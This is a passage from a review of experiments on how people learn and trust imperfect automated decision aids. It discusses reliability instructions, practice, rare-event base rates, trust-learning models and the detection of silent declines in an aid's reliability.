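Participants usually learn that the aid can be wrong, as the original synthesis required of the studies it included. Warden and colleagues told the imperfect group that the cues might not be perfectly reliable, without giving a number. They told the other group that the cue was always correct, but still asked them to check that the object matched the one they had seen.

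Telling people how reliable an aid is can change how reliable they think it is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a warehouse experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people were told that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. It was 75% reliable for everyone. Those who heard 60% underestimated its reliability, and so did those who heard the correct figure. Those who heard 90% gave more accurate estimates. The type of number also matters, because people use predictive values better than hit rates.

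Practice raises a similar problem because participants can also judge the aid from it. Chung and Yang gave participants 30 trials of the joystick task alone, then eight trials with both tasks. Those eight included at least one hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection, but eight trials cannot accurately represent a reliability of 62% or 70%. They therefore told participants, before and after practice, that the detector's reliability would be different in the experiment.

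In the headset study, people had seven practice trials, searching for the same plain blue block each time. This taught them how to use the cues but little about how the cues might fail. An experimenter who wants participants to start with an accurate impression needs a much longer practice phase. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that typically used 60 training trials, with 40 more if needed, to establish what an aid's normal performance looked like.

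Feedback during the experiment continues the training. After each trial, Chung and Yang showed participants whether there had been a threat, whether the detector had been right and how many points they had scored. Such feedback makes the scripted reliability easier to learn than it would be at work.

### What rare events cost

When events are as rare as they are in real work, experimenters have very few to study. With a base rate of 2%, a session of 250 trials contains five events. An aid with a hit rate of 80% detects four and misses one.

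The next table shows how the base rate affects such a session. It assumes a false-alarm rate of 20%, which keeps the aid's reliability at 0.80 throughout. The last column assumes about 15 seconds per trial, the pace of Chung and Yang's experiment.

| Base rate | Events | Misses | False alarms | Trials needed for 25 misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 25 | 25 | 250 | 1 hour |
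| 10% | 25 | 5 | 45 | 1,250 | 5 hours |
| 2% | 5 | 1 | 49 | 6,250 | 26 hours |

This is why many experimenters use base rates near 50%. They can then measure responses to hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections in a session of about an hour.

With one miss per participant, an experiment can detect only very large effects. In the Berlin experiment, people caught 75% of the misses made by the worst alarm and 51% of those made by the best. If two groups of 30 people differed by this much but each person encountered only one miss, the experiment would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

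Rare events are less of a problem for studying false alarms, which become slightly more common as the base rate falls. In Chung and Yang's 62% script, each participant met 36 false alarms, enough to measure compliance well, but only two misses. A researcher interested mainly in the cry-wolf effect can therefore use a lower, more realistic base rate than one interested in over-reliance on the aid's silence.

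Researchers can also spread the errors over more people. In the headset study, each of the 28 people given imperfect cues saw only two wrong cues of each type, or 56 per type across the group. The difference between the arrow and the picture was large enough to detect with so few errors. But each person's accuracy on wrong cues of one type could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so researchers can learn little from the data about how people differ.

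The remaining option is a very long session, which is practical only when each decision is quick. Kunar and colleagues gave each participant 5,000 mammogram trials at a base rate of 2%, so each participant saw 100 images with cancer.

Making events common makes an experiment less like real work, because the base rate affects both the PPV and how people search. An experiment with a 50% base rate can still compare two aids or test an explanation of how errors use up attention, but it is less reliable for predicting how often people in a real control room will obey an alarm or overlook an event. Experimenters can measure the difference the base rate makes by testing the same participants at both a high and a low base rate, as Kunar and colleagues did.

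### Whether participants notice the level

A script sets the aid's actual reliability, but people respond to what they have seen of it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect and give too much weight to its errors. The group with the worst alarm in the Berlin experiment was an exception, since its average estimate was accurate.

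After every ship, Hutchinson and colleagues asked participants to estimate how likely the aid was to be right about the next one. On average, the estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind and did not fully reach it. Strickland and colleagues then tested which theories of learning best explained the estimates of 240 participants in eight conditions.

One of these theories, the delta rule, says that people correct their estimate after each experience by a fixed share of their error:

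new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Suppose someone's estimate is 0.70 and α is 0.1. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.73 and an error lowers it to 0.63. If the aid's reliability stays at 70%, the estimate will fluctuate around 0.70 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. For much of the session, this person could not tell a 70% reliable aid from a 62% reliable one.

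The theory that fitted best overall was a version with two learners, one slow and one fast. In this version, people normally use the slow learner's estimate, but they switch to the fast learner's when the two differ enough to suggest that the aid has changed. This explains how a single recent error can have a large effect while people still keep a longer-term impression.

But individuals varied greatly. Among participants whose data clearly favoured one theory, the share best described as not learning at all ranged from 7% to 47% across conditions. The scripted reliability level may have had little effect on what these non-learners believed about the aid.

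Chung and Yang's trust ratings also suggest that small differences in reliability have little effect on trust. Their model starts from a person's initial trust and adds a fixed weight for each success or failure of the aid. It described 91 of the 130 participants well. With that group's average weights, the model predicts trust starting at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ending at 0.65 with the 62% aid and 0.68 with the 70% aid. This calculation is rough because averages of individual weights may not describe a typical person, but it implies that an eight-point difference in reliability changed final trust by about 0.03.

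The other participants' trust depended even less on the script. Chung and Yang called 25 of them "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low, and 14 "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated widely. All three types appeared at every reliability level, and their shares did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.67).

Disbelievers checked the photographs on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the main group. Chung and Yang scored detection on both speed and accuracy, and the disbelievers did no better at it. They did worse at the joystick task, and their total score was 963 out of 1,500, against 1,082 for the main group. So the group that more often followed a supposedly sub-threshold aid did better overall. This does not prove that the aid helped, since the disbelievers may have been worse at the joystick task for other reasons, and the scoring rewarded that task twice as much as detection.

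The experiment that Tan and colleagues analysed tested directly whether people notice a change. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. After training, the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined. Tan and colleagues estimated how large a fall would lead to a report half the time:

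| Trials since training | Fall needed, aid initially 75% reliable | Fall needed, aid initially 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The values for 20 trials are extrapolations, because no aid's reliability fell by more than 10 percentage points. After 100 trials, people seem to notice smaller declines in the less reliable aid, but this is partly because they were more inclined to report a decline whether or not one had occurred. According to the fitted model, an average participant would wrongly report a decline in 31% of sessions in which a 75% aid had not changed, compared with 9% for a 90% aid. When reliability had fallen by 10 points, the participant would correctly report a decline in 91% of sessions with the 75% aid and 94%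 with the 90% aid. People were therefore better at telling a real decline from no decline when the aid had started at 90%.

These participants had a long training phase for comparison and knew to watch for a decline. In most experiments with several reliability levels, each person experiences only one and has nothing to compare it with. People may then be unable to tell their level from one a few points higher or lower.

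Showing each person several levels may not solve this. In the first experiment of *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants used the 82% and 50% aids in separate sessions, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy more when it came from the 82% aid. In the second, trials with each aid and trials without one came in random order, and participants seemed to respond mainly to whether each piece of advice was right, and much less to which aid gave it. Separate blocks give participants a better chance to learn how reliable each aid is.

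*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines what makes the scripted level easier to learn by varying how much experience people have with an aid and how noticeable its errors are. It distinguishes sensitivity (whether estimates follow real differences between aids) from calibration (whether the estimates are accurate). A group could correctly rank a 90% reliable aid above a 70% reliable one and still underestimate both by 15 percentage points. Experimenters could detect both kinds of failure by asking participants to estimate the aid's reliability at the end of each condition.
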